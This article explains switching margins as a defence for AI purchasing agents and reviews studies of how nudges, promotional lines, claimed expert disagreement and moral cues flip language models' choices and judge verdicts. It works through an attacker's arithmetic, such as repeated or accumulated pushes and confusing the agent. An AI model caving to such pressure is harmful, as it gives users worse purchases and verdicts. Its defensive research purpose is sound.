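# Decision hysteresis and switching thresholds as a defence for AI agents

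## What a switching threshold is and what it is meant to prevent

A switching threshold is a rule that an agent keeps its current choice unless an alternative looks better by more than a fixed margin. Engineers have long used such rules to stop machines from flickering between two states. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system's present state depends on its past states as well as its present input. AI agents are programs built on language models that take actions on a user's behalf. A switching threshold could serve as a defence against manipulation for them, because other parties can often talk an agent out of a decision it has just made. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), for example, GPT-4o, now an old model, kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases after sustained misleading persuasion.

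Take a company that lets an AI agent choose its supplier of packaging. The agent scores each offer out of 100 for price, quality and delivery. Supplier A gets 71 and supplier B gets 70, so the agent picks A. Before the order goes out, B sends a message. Leading manufacturers prefer B, it says, and has the agent given enough weight to flexibility? B's price, goods and delivery dates are what they were an hour ago. The agent scores the offers again, B comes out at 72, and the order goes to B. (The numbers here are invented, and the same two suppliers will serve as the example throughout.)

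The *incumbent* is the agent's current choice, here A. The *challenger* is the option proposed to replace it, here B. A *flip* is a switch from the incumbent to the challenger, whether for good or bad reasons. The *push*, written b, is the amount an attacker's message adds to the challenger's score without any change in the challenger's real value. B's push was 2 points. If B had instead cut its price and the agent had added 2 points for the saving, the push would have been zero and the flip would have been sensible.

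The *switching margin*, written h, is the amount by which the challenger's score must exceed the incumbent's before the agent switches. With a margin of 5, B would have needed a score above 76, and its message would have failed.

### Why near-ties are the weak point

B's message worked because the gap was a single point. Had A scored 83, the same 2 points would have changed nothing.

How much a one-point lead means depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose each score has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2). If the errors are also normally distributed and nothing else favours either supplier, there is about a 41% chance that B is really the better choice. This is a *near-tie*, meaning that the estimated difference in value is small compared with the error of the estimate.

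The same arithmetic explains why nobody notices the manipulation. An auditor who scored both offers afresh, with errors of the same size, would put B ahead about 43% of the time. An order to B, with a note in the log about flexibility, looks reasonable because a careful person might well have placed it. If A had led by 12 points, the auditor would put B ahead only about 2% of the time, and the order would stand out.

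Language models behave roughly as this picture predicts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is a logistic function of the gap between their strengths. At a gap of 0.1 the stronger item wins about 52% of comparisons, and at a gap of 3 about 95%. Brocai and Becker asked six language models which of two school texts was easier to understand, showing each pair twice with the order reversed. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart and in 66% of the closest ones. When it changed its verdict, it nearly always favoured whichever text came first. Order has nothing to do with how readable a text is, so a small, irrelevant influence was often enough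 to decide close pairs. Sales talk seems to have a similar effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that short promotional phrases moved GPT-5's choices by 13 percentage points for ordinary pairs of products and by 53 points for pairs with equal ratings and prices.

One could object that losing a near-tie does little harm, since the company is hardly worse off with B if A and B are almost equally good. Brocai and Becker make the related point that when models act as judges, inconsistency on close pairs only slightly reduces the accuracy of the final ranking, partly because random reversals average out over many comparisons.

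That is less comforting for a purchasing agent, because its estimates are close but the suppliers themselves may not be. On the figures above, there is about one chance in six that A is really better by more than 5 points. Random errors also tend to cancel, since they help A about as often as B, but errors that a supplier causes do not. If B has a persuasive message, it can win one near-tie after another, gaining a contract each time while each buyer loses a little.

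### The thermostat and the Schmitt trigger

A thermostat shows how a margin deals with small disturbances. Suppose it is meant to keep a room at about 20 °C, and it turns the heater on below 18 °C and off above 22 °C. On a cold evening, the room is at 21 °C and the heater is off. The heater stays off as the room cools through 20 and 19 °C, then comes on just below 18 °C. It keeps running as the room warms back through 19, 20 and 21 °C, and goes off once the temperature passes 22 °C.

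At 20 degrees, the heater was off while the room was cooling and on while it was warming, so its state depends on past temperatures as well as the current one. With a single threshold at 20 degrees, only the current reading would matter, and a sensor that wavered by a tenth of a degree could turn the heater on and off repeatedly. Using two thresholds prevents this, but the room then spends part of the evening at 18 or 22 degrees when the people in it want 20.

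The Schmitt trigger is an electronic circuit that works on the same principle. Otto Schmitt invented it in 1934, when he was a graduate student, as a result of his study of nerve impulses in squid. The circuit turns a varying voltage into one of two outputs, high or low. If its upper threshold is 3 volts and its lower threshold is 2 volts, the output goes high when the input rises past 3 volts and stays high until the input falls below 2 volts. Between the two thresholds, the output stays as it was. A signal that jitters between 2.4 and 2.6 volts therefore doesn't change the output, but it would repeatedly switch a plain comparator, which has only one threshold, if that threshold were 2.5 volts.

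The circuit uses feedback to keep its two thresholds apart. In one common design, it adds part of its output to its input, so a high output helps keep the input above the switching point. Without the feedback, the two thresholds would be the same and the circuit would be a plain comparator.

A switching margin treats scores in much the same way. With a margin of 5, the agent in effect adds 5 points to the score of its current supplier, whether A or B, in every later comparison, so it keeps that supplier as long as the two scores are within 5 points of each other. Two agents comparing identical offers could therefore have different suppliers only because they chose differently last week. With a margin of zero, the agent picks whichever offer scores higher at that moment.

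Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, applies the idea to robots that plan their own routes. In one example, two long corridors lead to the same goal, and their costs differ by about 1%. The robot replans at every step, and tiny changes in its cost estimates send it towards one corridor and then the other, so it never gets far down either. Howard counts two plans as nearly tied when the second-best costs at most 1 to 3% more than the best, and lists near-ties among the main causes of this kind of dithering. Part of his remedy is a "margin-to-switch gate", which lets the robot accept a new plan only if it beats the plan it has committed to by a fixed amount, with exceptions for matters such as a safety risk.

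Howard's gate is a switching threshold in the sense used here, but it has to withstand only rounding errors, sensor noise and drifting estimates. None of these is a deliberate attempt to steer the robot in his grid world into the left-hand corridor. A supplier who wants an order can choose what to write and make the disturbance as large as its powers of persuasion allow. The success of hysteresis in thermostats and circuits is therefore a reason to try it against manipulation, but only weak evidence that it will work.

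### Rules that look similar

Agents often contain other rules that are easy to mistake for a switching threshold. A confidence threshold, for instance, determines whether an agent answers at all. An agent that had to be 80% sure before acting would have passed the question to a person instead of choosing A, because at 71 to 70 it could be only about 59% sure.

Such a rule does filter out unstable judgments. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) contains a test of JEV, a model that compares pairs of statements. Swapping the order of the statements changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.50, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. But a confidence threshold has no memory, and the challenger can pass it as easily as the incumbent. Suppose a message lifts B to 75. The agent is now about 83% sure that B is better, so the confidence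 rule lets the order go to B, while a switching margin of 5 keeps it with A. (If the agent demanded 80% confidence specifically for *leaving* A, that would be a switching threshold in different units, equal to a margin of about 3.6 points.)

A real cost of switching also makes an agent stay put, but for a different reason. If cancelling with A means paying a fee worth 4 points, even an agent that trusts every score completely should keep A until B leads by more than 4.

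Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out a more general version, in which an agent finds partway through that its plan has broken and can repair it, make a new one or give up the goal. Changing a plan is disruptive in itself, because people may have approved it and other agents may be relying on it. In Tewari's baseline example, the plan has 30 actions and the damage reaches half of them. A new plan is worth 40, with 3 deducted for computing it. The repaired plan is worth about 2.8 less, with about 2.6 deducted, so repair is worse by about 2.4 before disruption is counted. However, replanning changes the plan by 24 actions and repair by fewer than 4. If the disruption to other people is greater than about 0.12 per changed action, the agent should keep the repaired plan even though a better one is available.

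Tewari also proves that when disruptions keep coming and every revision has some minimum cost, the agent should tolerate some mismatch and keep a plan it would not choose if it were starting over. He interprets guards like Howard's as a sensible response to this cost. If revising costs nothing, the agent should replan at every disturbance. These results are about a model, which Tewari checked by computation but not by experiments on deployed agents.

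If the company can change supplier at no cost, Tewari's argument gives it no reason to stay with A. A margin against manipulation needs a different justification, which is that somebody may have inflated B's score. It therefore seems best for the agent to account for the cancellation fee and the margin separately. The agent can look up the fee in the contract and include it when comparing the offers, then add the margin. With a fee worth 4 points and a margin of 5, B must lead by more than 9 points. If A waives the fee, B must still lead by more than 5.

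An absolute rule also differs from a switching margin. The company may forbid its agent to buy from any firm under sanctions. No discount affects that rule, and it applies to A and B regardless of which one the agent chose first. A switching margin favours A only because A is the incumbent, and a large enough difference in score overrides it. If B halves its price and its score rises to 85, the agent switches, as it should. It would also switch if a lie raised B's score by 15 points. Raising the margin without limit would prevent this, but it would turn the threshold into an absolute rule in favour of whichever firm came first, and the agent would keep ordering from A even after A had gone bankrupt.

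### The same margin stops a correction

The idea draws on three older practices. The mechanism comes from control systems, where one threshold triggers a switch and another triggers the switch back. Legal precedent adds the principle that overturning a settled decision should take more than a slightly better argument for the other side. Status-quo defaults add the rule of keeping the present arrangement when nobody can rank the options.

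A switching threshold makes an AI agent's choices more stable, but it also makes the agent keep some choices it should change. Suppose that the day after the agent chose A, an independent inspection shows that it had underrated B's quality. An honest rescoring puts B at 74, 3 points ahead of A, but an agent with a switching margin of 5 points keeps A. It would also have kept A if empty praise had raised B's score to 74, because the threshold depends only on the scores.

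Each point added to the margin means a manipulator must shift the scores by one more point, but it also means the agent will ignore honest corrections that are one point larger. If the original choice was wrong, the threshold can keep the agent from correcting it, a problem known as *entrenchment*. The risk is greatest in near-ties, where the agent most needs protection but the evidence that the incumbent is better is also weakest. When the suppliers scored 71 and 70, there was a 41% chance that the agent's original choice was wrong.

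## How easily AI agents' close decisions are moved

A switching margin protects whichever option the agent currently holds, so it also protects the result of a manipulation that happens before the agent first chooses. Suppose supplier B had sent its message before the agent scored either offer. The agent would have given B 72 and A 71, and B would have become the incumbent. With a margin of 5, A would then have needed more than 77 to win the order.

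A switching threshold can help when someone tries to change a decision the agent has already made, but not when the influence is already present at the agent's first choice. Experiments have tested both cases, though most of the work on shopping agents tests the second.

### Influence before the first choice

A *nudge* is a detail of presentation, such as a preselected option, that steers a choice without removing any alternative. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested nudges on language models with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding unknown numbers of several prizes. The player can see how many points each prize is worth, but must give up points, usually 2 at a time, to see how many of one prize a basket holds. If prize X is worth 20 points and prize Y is worth 10, a basket with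 six of X and three of Y is worth 150. The player's score is the value of the chosen basket minus the points given up. Eight models played, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest from early 2025.

In half the games of one experiment, the player first had to accept or decline a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. People ended up with that basket in 51% of games without the default offer and in 88% with it. When the basket was the default, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

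Accepting the default was usually sensible, since a basket with many prizes tends to be a good one, and GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 with a default. Suggestions are a better test of manipulation, because the game recommended a basket at random at the start and showed its largest entry for free. People took the recommended basket in 37% of games, and the models took it in 62% to 99%. GPT-4o scored as well as people without a suggestion (about 171 points), but no more than 159 with one, when people scored 172.

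A third nudge, highlighting, reduced the number of points needed to look at one particular prize from 3 to 1, and raised the share of people who looked at that prize first from 58% to 81%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini went above 81%, but most of the other models were below it. The models differed from people more clearly when the highlighted prize was a poor one to look at, because people then held back from looking at it more than any model did. The word "hypersensitive" in the paper's title therefore fits the models' response to suggestions better than their response to highlighting.

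Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove these effects, and neither did showing them games that people had played. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), the journal version of this work, reports that recent reasoning models sometimes return to about the human level of sensitivity, but they do so inconsistently and use a substantial amount of computation.

The consumer-choice experiments of Cherep and colleagues, which also supplied the GPT-5 figures given earlier, are closer to what a purchasing agent does. The agent had two product pages open in a web browser and had to put one product in the cart. The products were in the same category, with ratings within 10 percentage points of each other and prices within 50%. The researchers either added a line of text under one title, such as "This product is a best seller!", or left both pages unchanged. They used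 ten different lines and 17 models, and 30 people made the same kind of choices.

The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a product when it carried one of these lines.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
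| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they cover the same pairs of products with only the prices changed. The added line had more than twice as much effect on GPT-5 once the price gap was gone. It appeared to have no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, but that model almost always chose whichever product it saw first, so a seller could have controlled its choice through the order of the pages.

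The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. On ordinary pairs, GPT-5 and o3 responded to the added lines about as much as people did. Nobody tested people on the matched pairs, and they too might choose the best seller when nothing else separates two products. GPT-5 and people differed much more in how they responded to ratings. A higher rating raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 62 percentage points and people's by 5.

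Some of the lines also changed what the buyer would get. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had the second-largest average effect, is a real benefit. The largest average effect came from a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, which would be good evidence of quality if true. The figures in the table therefore mix the push, as defined here, with reasonable responses to a better offer.

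Cherep and colleagues think that many of the agents follow simple rules in a fixed order, comparing ratings first and then prices if the ratings are equal. When ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price on GPT-5's choices rose from 25 points to 76. The size of a gap in price or rating mattered little. If the agents do work this way, two products tie when they match on the one or two attributes the agent checks, even if they differ a good deal in overall value. A supplier might then need only to match its rival's rating and price for a line of praise to win the order.

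In these experiments, an instruction helped where a threshold could not. Telling six of the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of those recommendations. When told that the user valued them highly, the agents followed them almost every time. But whoever writes the instruction has to know in advance which kind of influence to warn about.

Nudges affect newer models too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 shopping agents. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery shop. The agents used a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents saw a preselected default, some saw a nudge based on social influence, and the rest saw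 neither. Each ran with reasoning either off or set high.

Both nudges, the default and social influence, changed what the agents bought. Reasoning weakened the effect of the default, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. A company that increases its agent's reasoning to protect it from defaults may therefore make it more susceptible to social influence.

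### Reversing a decision already made

In some basket games, the suggestion came after the player had already chosen a basket. A sixth basket appeared, with its largest entry revealed for free, and the player could switch to it. People ended up with the new basket in 34% of these games. Most of the models took it more often, and they sometimes gave up a better basket for it. Other switches were reasonable, because the revealed entry provided some information.

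Two models were harder to move with a late suggestion than people were. Gemini 1.5 Flash took the basket suggested late in 13% of games and o3-mini in 15%, although both had taken early suggestions in at least 62% of games. Having already chosen seems to have made these models resistant, much as a switching margin would. They may instead have ignored the late suggestion because they had already looked inside several baskets and had enough information to do without it.

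*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested reversal more directly. Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare other models' answers and pick the better one. The study examined what happens when somebody argues with the judge after its verdict. The judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (both from 2024), compared two ready-made answers to each of 100 prompts from two standard collections, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

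The judges rarely changed their verdicts unless they were challenged. When the researchers repeated the question word for word, the judges changed 2 of their 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged the judges' first verdicts in three ways: by expressing doubt, by claiming that outside experts disagreed, and by giving an argument for the other answer. Overall, 49% of the verdicts flipped. The claim about experts flipped the most, 74%, even though it contained no information about the answers themselves.

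Some of these flips corrected mistakes, and wrong verdicts flipped somewhat more often than right ones. But most of the first verdicts were right, so more verdicts could be made wrong than corrected. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the flips went against the human preference. After the claim about experts, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%. The judges' stated confidence gave no warning of a flip, because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100.

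The 49% doesn't show whether the challenges persuaded the judges or merely unsettled them, because there were only two answers and each challenge favoured the one the judge hadn't chosen. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second, counterbalanced test, in which they chose the answer to favour without regard to the first verdict, so about half the challenges supported the judge's original choice.

In this test, 19.4% of the verdicts changed, and the claim about experts again changed the most, at 31.7%. But there was no net movement towards the favoured answer. The judges ended up with it in 49.4% of cases, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request.

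These figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved to the favoured answer and about 11% moved away from it. Judges changed their verdict roughly 18% of the time when the challenge opposed it and roughly 21% of the time when the challenge supported it. Being challenged seems to have made the judges less settled without steering them toward the answer the challenge favoured. The 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% from the main test, since the challenge opposed the verdict in both cases. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the wording of the challenges, so treating 49% as a general rate would be unwise.

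An attacker can still benefit from flips that don't favour a particular option. If A and B are the only suppliers, B gains whenever the agent abandons A. With ten suppliers, the agent might switch to any of the other nine, so B would gain much less. These flips are more like noise in a thermostat's sensor than a push towards one option, and a margin handles such noise well if it is larger than the typical swing. The judges in this experiment gave verdicts, not scores, so the size of the swings is unknown.

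Dutta and Moharir also made the three challenges one after another, in the counterbalanced version. After the expression of doubt, 10% of the verdicts differed from the original. This rose to 39% after the claim about experts, then fell to 19% after the argument, as many of the judges returned to their first verdict. A purchasing agent might not be able to go back, because it could have placed the order while its decision was reversed.

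### Conflicts between values

A choice can also be close because each option serves a different value. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tested such choices with five model families, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one task, the model had to choose which of two groups of people to save from death. A second task used ambiguous questions about social groups, and a third used everyday dilemmas.

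The researchers asked each question without a cue, then with a short cue favouring one option, and then with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. The cue came with the question, so it influenced the model's first choice, and a switching threshold would not have helped. On average, the cues shifted the models' choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Running the questions again without a cue shifted them by only 1 to 3 points.

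The most extreme example was DeepSeek V3.2 on questions about older and younger people. Without a cue, it chose one group 47% of the time. Adding a single sentence about which group a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed that rate to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

Some cues backfired. In the life-saving task, about 18% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, and the figure was 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The models' written reasoning often contained objections about fairness or discrimination, as though they were correcting for pressure they had noticed. A supplier that sent such an agent an untested message could therefore help its rival.

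Reasoning again changed which influences worked. In the life-saving task, it greatly weakened the effect of emotional appeals and statements of the user's preference, but more than tripled the effect of showing the model three examples in which the smaller group had been saved. Blandfort and colleagues suggest that the models discount pressure but treat examples as evidence about what the task requires. The shopping results fit this explanation if a reasoning agent takes other people's choices as evidence about quality, though neither experiment tested that.

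In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) studied how moral advice changes over a conversation. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half faced by people in everyday life and half by AI agents. A scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The models giving advice were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro, all considerably newer than the judges in Dutta and Moharir's experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored all the advice, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

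Irrelevant talk about the weather left the models' advice unchanged, while relevant new facts moved it by up to 0.66 on average in the everyday dilemmas. The order of the two reasons made no significant difference when the user gave both in one message, but the later reason counted for more when the user waited for an answer before giving it. Depending on the model, swapping the order then reversed the advice on whether to act in 13% to 22% of cases. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%.

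A switching threshold would work against this preference for the latest argument, but it could also make a model favour the first argument. Suppose a user gives a model only the reason for acting, and the model advises the user to act. To change that advice, the reason against acting then has to be stronger than the reason for acting by more than the margin. If the two reasons are equally good, the model keeps its advice. It would have kept the opposite advice if the user had started with the reason against acting, so the order would still decide the outcome.

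Tennant and colleagues also had the user state a view near the beginning, before the model had given any advice. This moved the final advice of the GPT and Gemini models towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points (2% to 6.5% of the scale), and by as much as 1.5 points in individual dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. The average effect is small compared with the judge experiment, where 49% of verdicts flipped. This doesn't prove that newer models hold their decisions better, because here the user stated a view only once and nobody challenged a decision the model had already made.

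### Whether closer choices flip more often

The argument for a threshold assumes that near-ties are especially easy to flip. The consumer-choice experiments support this for first choices, since most of the models responded more strongly to the added lines when ratings and prices were equal. However, the experiments varied only the visible attributes and did not measure how uncertain the agents were about which product was better. The basket game compared good suggestions with bad ones, which does not separate close decisions from clear ones, because a suggested basket can be slightly or far worse than the best one.

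The evidence on reversals is indirect, because Dutta and Moharir did not measure the difference in quality between the two answers. They did record whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed at first. When the challenge opposed the first verdict, 43% of verdicts flipped on the 83 pairs where the judges had agreed, and 75% on the 17 where they had disagreed. Disagreement between judges is a reasonable sign that a choice is close. The difference in flip rates is large, but it rests on only 17 pairs with disagreement and two old models from the same family.

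Blandfort and colleagues used a different indicator, which was how strongly a model leaned towards one option without a cue. In the life-saving task, they found no clear relation between this leaning and how far cues moved the model. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, partly because they measured movement in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option). The same shift in log-odds changes the probability more when a choice is close. A shift of 1 can take a model from choosing an option 50% of the time to 73%, but it takes a model at 95% down only to 87%. A cue could therefore shift the log-odds equally in every choice and still mostly flip the close ones.

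The indicator is also doubtful in this task because the groups varied in size and each choice rate was an average over many comparisons. A model that always saved the larger group would have a 50% choice rate between men and women, even though none of its decisions were close.

Tennant and colleagues used only dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Their results show that advice on hard questions can depend on the order of the arguments, but they didn't test whether advice on easier questions is more stable. To find out whether a particular purchasing agent reverses close decisions more often than clear ones, a company would need to record both suppliers' scores and the typical error in those scores at each decision, challenge the decisions afterwards, and compare how often the agent reverses them at different score gaps.

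## The switching rule and the protection it gives

The scores and errors in such a record would also let the company work out how much protection a given margin provides. The agent switches only if

challenger's score − incumbent's score > h

and otherwise keeps the incumbent. Only the difference counts, so a message that takes 2 points off A helps B as much as one that adds 2 points to B, and b can stand for either.

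### The price of a flip

Let d be how much better the incumbent really is than the challenger. If the agent scores both offers without error, a push of b puts the challenger's score b − d above the incumbent's, and the agent switches when b − d is greater than the margin h. The attacker therefore needs a push greater than h + d. In the earlier example, A was better by 1 point and the margin was 5, so the push had to be greater than 6 points, which is why B needed a score above 76.

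If the challenger is really better, d is negative and a smaller push is enough to cause a switch. With a margin of 5, B needs a push of only 2 points if it is really better by 3, and none if it is better by more than 5.

Real scores contain errors, and these turn the price into a probability. Suppose the error in the difference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The agent then switches if the error is greater than h + d − b, which happens with probability

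p = 1 − Φ((h + d − b)/s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the attacker makes n attempts and each brings a fresh, independent error, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For simplicity, we measure everything in units of s, so s = 1. The table shows the chance that the order goes to B, assuming A is actually better by 0.1.

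| Margin h | One attempt, no push | 20 attempts, no push | One attempt, push of 1 | 20 attempts, push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 14% | 95% | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 30% | 14% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.8% | 30% |

Without a margin, B has a 46% chance of winning the order just by getting the agent to compare the offers again. A margin of 2 cuts this to 1.8% and a margin of 3 to 0.1%. Over 20 attempts, these chances rise to 30% and 2%. A push of 1 cancels one unit of margin, so a margin of 3 against a push of 1 gives A the same protection as a margin of 2 against no push.

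Resisting repetition takes much less extra margin than resisting persuasion. To keep the chance of a flip at 5%, the agent needs a margin of about 2.7 against 20 attempts without a push, and about 3.8 against 1,000. Fifty times as many attempts therefore raise the required margin by about one unit, about as much as one extra unit of push does.

In the earlier example, the typical error in the difference was about 4.2 points, so the 5-point margin was about 1.2 units. If the error were independent in each comparison and A were better by 0.1 units (0.4 of a point), a single new comparison would have about a 10% chance of flipping the decision. The chance that at least one of 20 comparisons would flip it is about 88%. B's 2-point push would raise the chance for a single comparison from 10% to 21%.

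The 20-attempt figures are too pessimistic if the agent tends to repeat its errors. An agent that misjudges A's packaging in the same way every time gives B fewer independent chances. If half the variance comes from such a lasting error, 20 attempts against a margin of 2 succeed about 16% of the time instead of 30%. Dutta and Moharir's judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same question again, which suggests that simply repeating a question may add little new error.

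When challenged, the same judges changed about a fifth of their verdicts in the counterbalanced test, whichever answer the challenge favoured. In the formula, such a challenge raises s and leaves b unchanged. If it doubles s, the chance of a flip at a margin of 3 rises from 0.1% to 6%, whereas a push of 1 would raise it only to 1.8%. An attacker facing a wide margin may therefore do better by confusing the agent than by persuading it a little.

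The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare, but a language model may make them more often. Suppose one comparison in 100 goes badly wrong, perhaps because the agent reads a price in the wrong currency, and half of these mistakes favour B by more than any reasonable margin. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds against a margin of 3 is then about 11%, and widening the margin hardly helps.

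### Small pushes that add up

So far, every attempt has started from the same scores. An agent with a memory may instead store B's revised score and add the next change to it. Suppose there is no noise and each message pushes by 0.3, which is far below the margin. With d = 0.1 and h = 2, the total push must still exceed 2.1. Seven messages bring it to exactly 2.1, so the eighth flips the decision.

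Errors also build up in a stored score. If each of 20 updates adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the stored difference passes the margin of 2 about 55% of the time without any push, compared with 30% when the agent starts afresh at each attempt.

If the agent returns to the original scores before every comparison, the pushes don't add up. Each push of 0.3 then has to overcome the whole margin by itself, and without noise none succeeds. With noise the protection is weaker, and a series of 20 such pushes succeeds about 52% of the time.

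Resetting also loses honest evidence that arrives in small pieces. Suppose eight former customers of B write to the agent, a week apart, and each gives a true account that should raise B's score by 0.3. Together, the letters would put B 2.3 ahead, more than the margin, but an agent that weighs each letter alone against the original scores keeps A. A price cut would survive the reset because it is part of B's offer, but evidence that exists only in past messages would not.

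### Tests that add up evidence

Sequential statistical tests add up evidence in a way that the amount of evidence alone doesn't determine the result. They keep a running total but measure each observation against a fixed baseline.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses. For each observation, the tester divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, takes the logarithm and adds the result to a running total. The test ends when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit.

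Suppose the agent makes a fresh comparison whenever it receives a message, and tests whether B leads by 1 or the suppliers are equal. With s = 1, a comparison that puts B ahead by x adds x − 0.5 to the total. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are about 2.9 and −2.9. If the comparisons keep putting B ahead by 0.8, each adds 0.3 and the tenth decides for B. If B instead sends its pushes of 0.3 while A is really better by 0.1, the comparisons average 0.2. Each then adds about −0.3, and the test decides for A after roughly ten, even though the same pushes wore down the stored score.

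Wald's test ends once it has decided for A, so it doesn't suit an agent that should stay open to later evidence. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has no such end point. After each comparison, the agent replaces its total C with C + x − k, or with zero if that is negative, and it switches when C passes a limit. A comparison counts for B only if x exceeds the allowance k. Since C never goes below zero, years of good service from A don't offset evidence of a later decline.

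The next table shows the average number of comparisons before the agent switches to B. It compares this method, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, to a plain margin of 2 where the agent resets the scores each time. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Situation | Plain margin | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| A better by 0.1, no push | 56 | 670 |
| A better by 0.1, push of 0.3 every time | 28 | 100 |
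| A better by 0.1, push of 1 every time | 7 | 10 |
| B better by 1, no push | 6 | 8 |

With CUSUM, the agent takes slightly longer to recognise a better supplier, and noise alone takes about 12 times as long to make it switch. CUSUM adds very little protection against pushes of 1, because a push that comes with every message looks like a real lead. Any push greater than d + k, here 0.6, makes the total drift upwards, and a higher limit then only delays the switch. The attacker now has to reach a minimum push per message instead of a minimum total.

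Both methods, in this form, also assume that the observations are independent, so neither ten copies of one testimonial nor ten testimonials that B itself wrote count as ten observations.

Research on e-values gives precise rules for combining evidence when independence is in doubt. An e-value is a non-negative measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Suppose the hypothesis is that B is no better than A, and each of ten testimonials has an e-value of 2. If the testimonials are independent, the agent may multiply their e-values (*E-values*, 2019), and five are enough to pass 20 (2^5 = 32).

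If the testimonials may depend on each other in any way, the agent must take an average, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The average of ten 2s is 2, so the other nine testimonials add nothing to the first. This discards a lot of evidence if the testimonials were independent, but *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that essentially no other rule that treats all pieces of evidence alike does better under arbitrary dependence.

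When evidence arrives in sequence, the agent can take a middle course and multiply the e-values together, provided each new one still averages at most 1 given everything that came before. An attacker who words each message to suit the agent's last reply may violate that condition. If B can write a testimonial that scores 2 whether or not B is any better, the score is not an e-value, and no way of combining such scores will remove the push toward B.

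### Switching rules from control engineering

Control engineers use switching margins when they don't know exactly how a machine will behave. They prepare several controllers, each designed for one possible model of the machine. A supervising program keeps a running error score for each model, based on its predictions of the machine's output, and switches to the controller whose model has the lowest score. If two scores are close, the program may switch back and forth endlessly, which engineers call chattering.

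Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992), in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, studied an algorithm that Middleton and colleagues had published in 1988. The algorithm replaces the current controller only when another controller's cost is lower by a fixed amount h. This is the switching rule above, with low costs in place of high scores.

Engineers can prove that the switching eventually stops if h is positive, the number of controllers is finite, costs never fall, and at least one controller's cost stays below some ceiling (Alhajri and Safonov, 2011, *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control*).

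The reason is that a rejected controller can return only after the lowest cost has risen by at least h. When the program rejects a controller, that controller's cost is h above the lowest, and costs never fall. The lowest cost cannot rise past the ceiling, so the program can choose each controller only a limited number of times. If costs start at zero, the ceiling is 10 and the margin h is 2, that limit is six.

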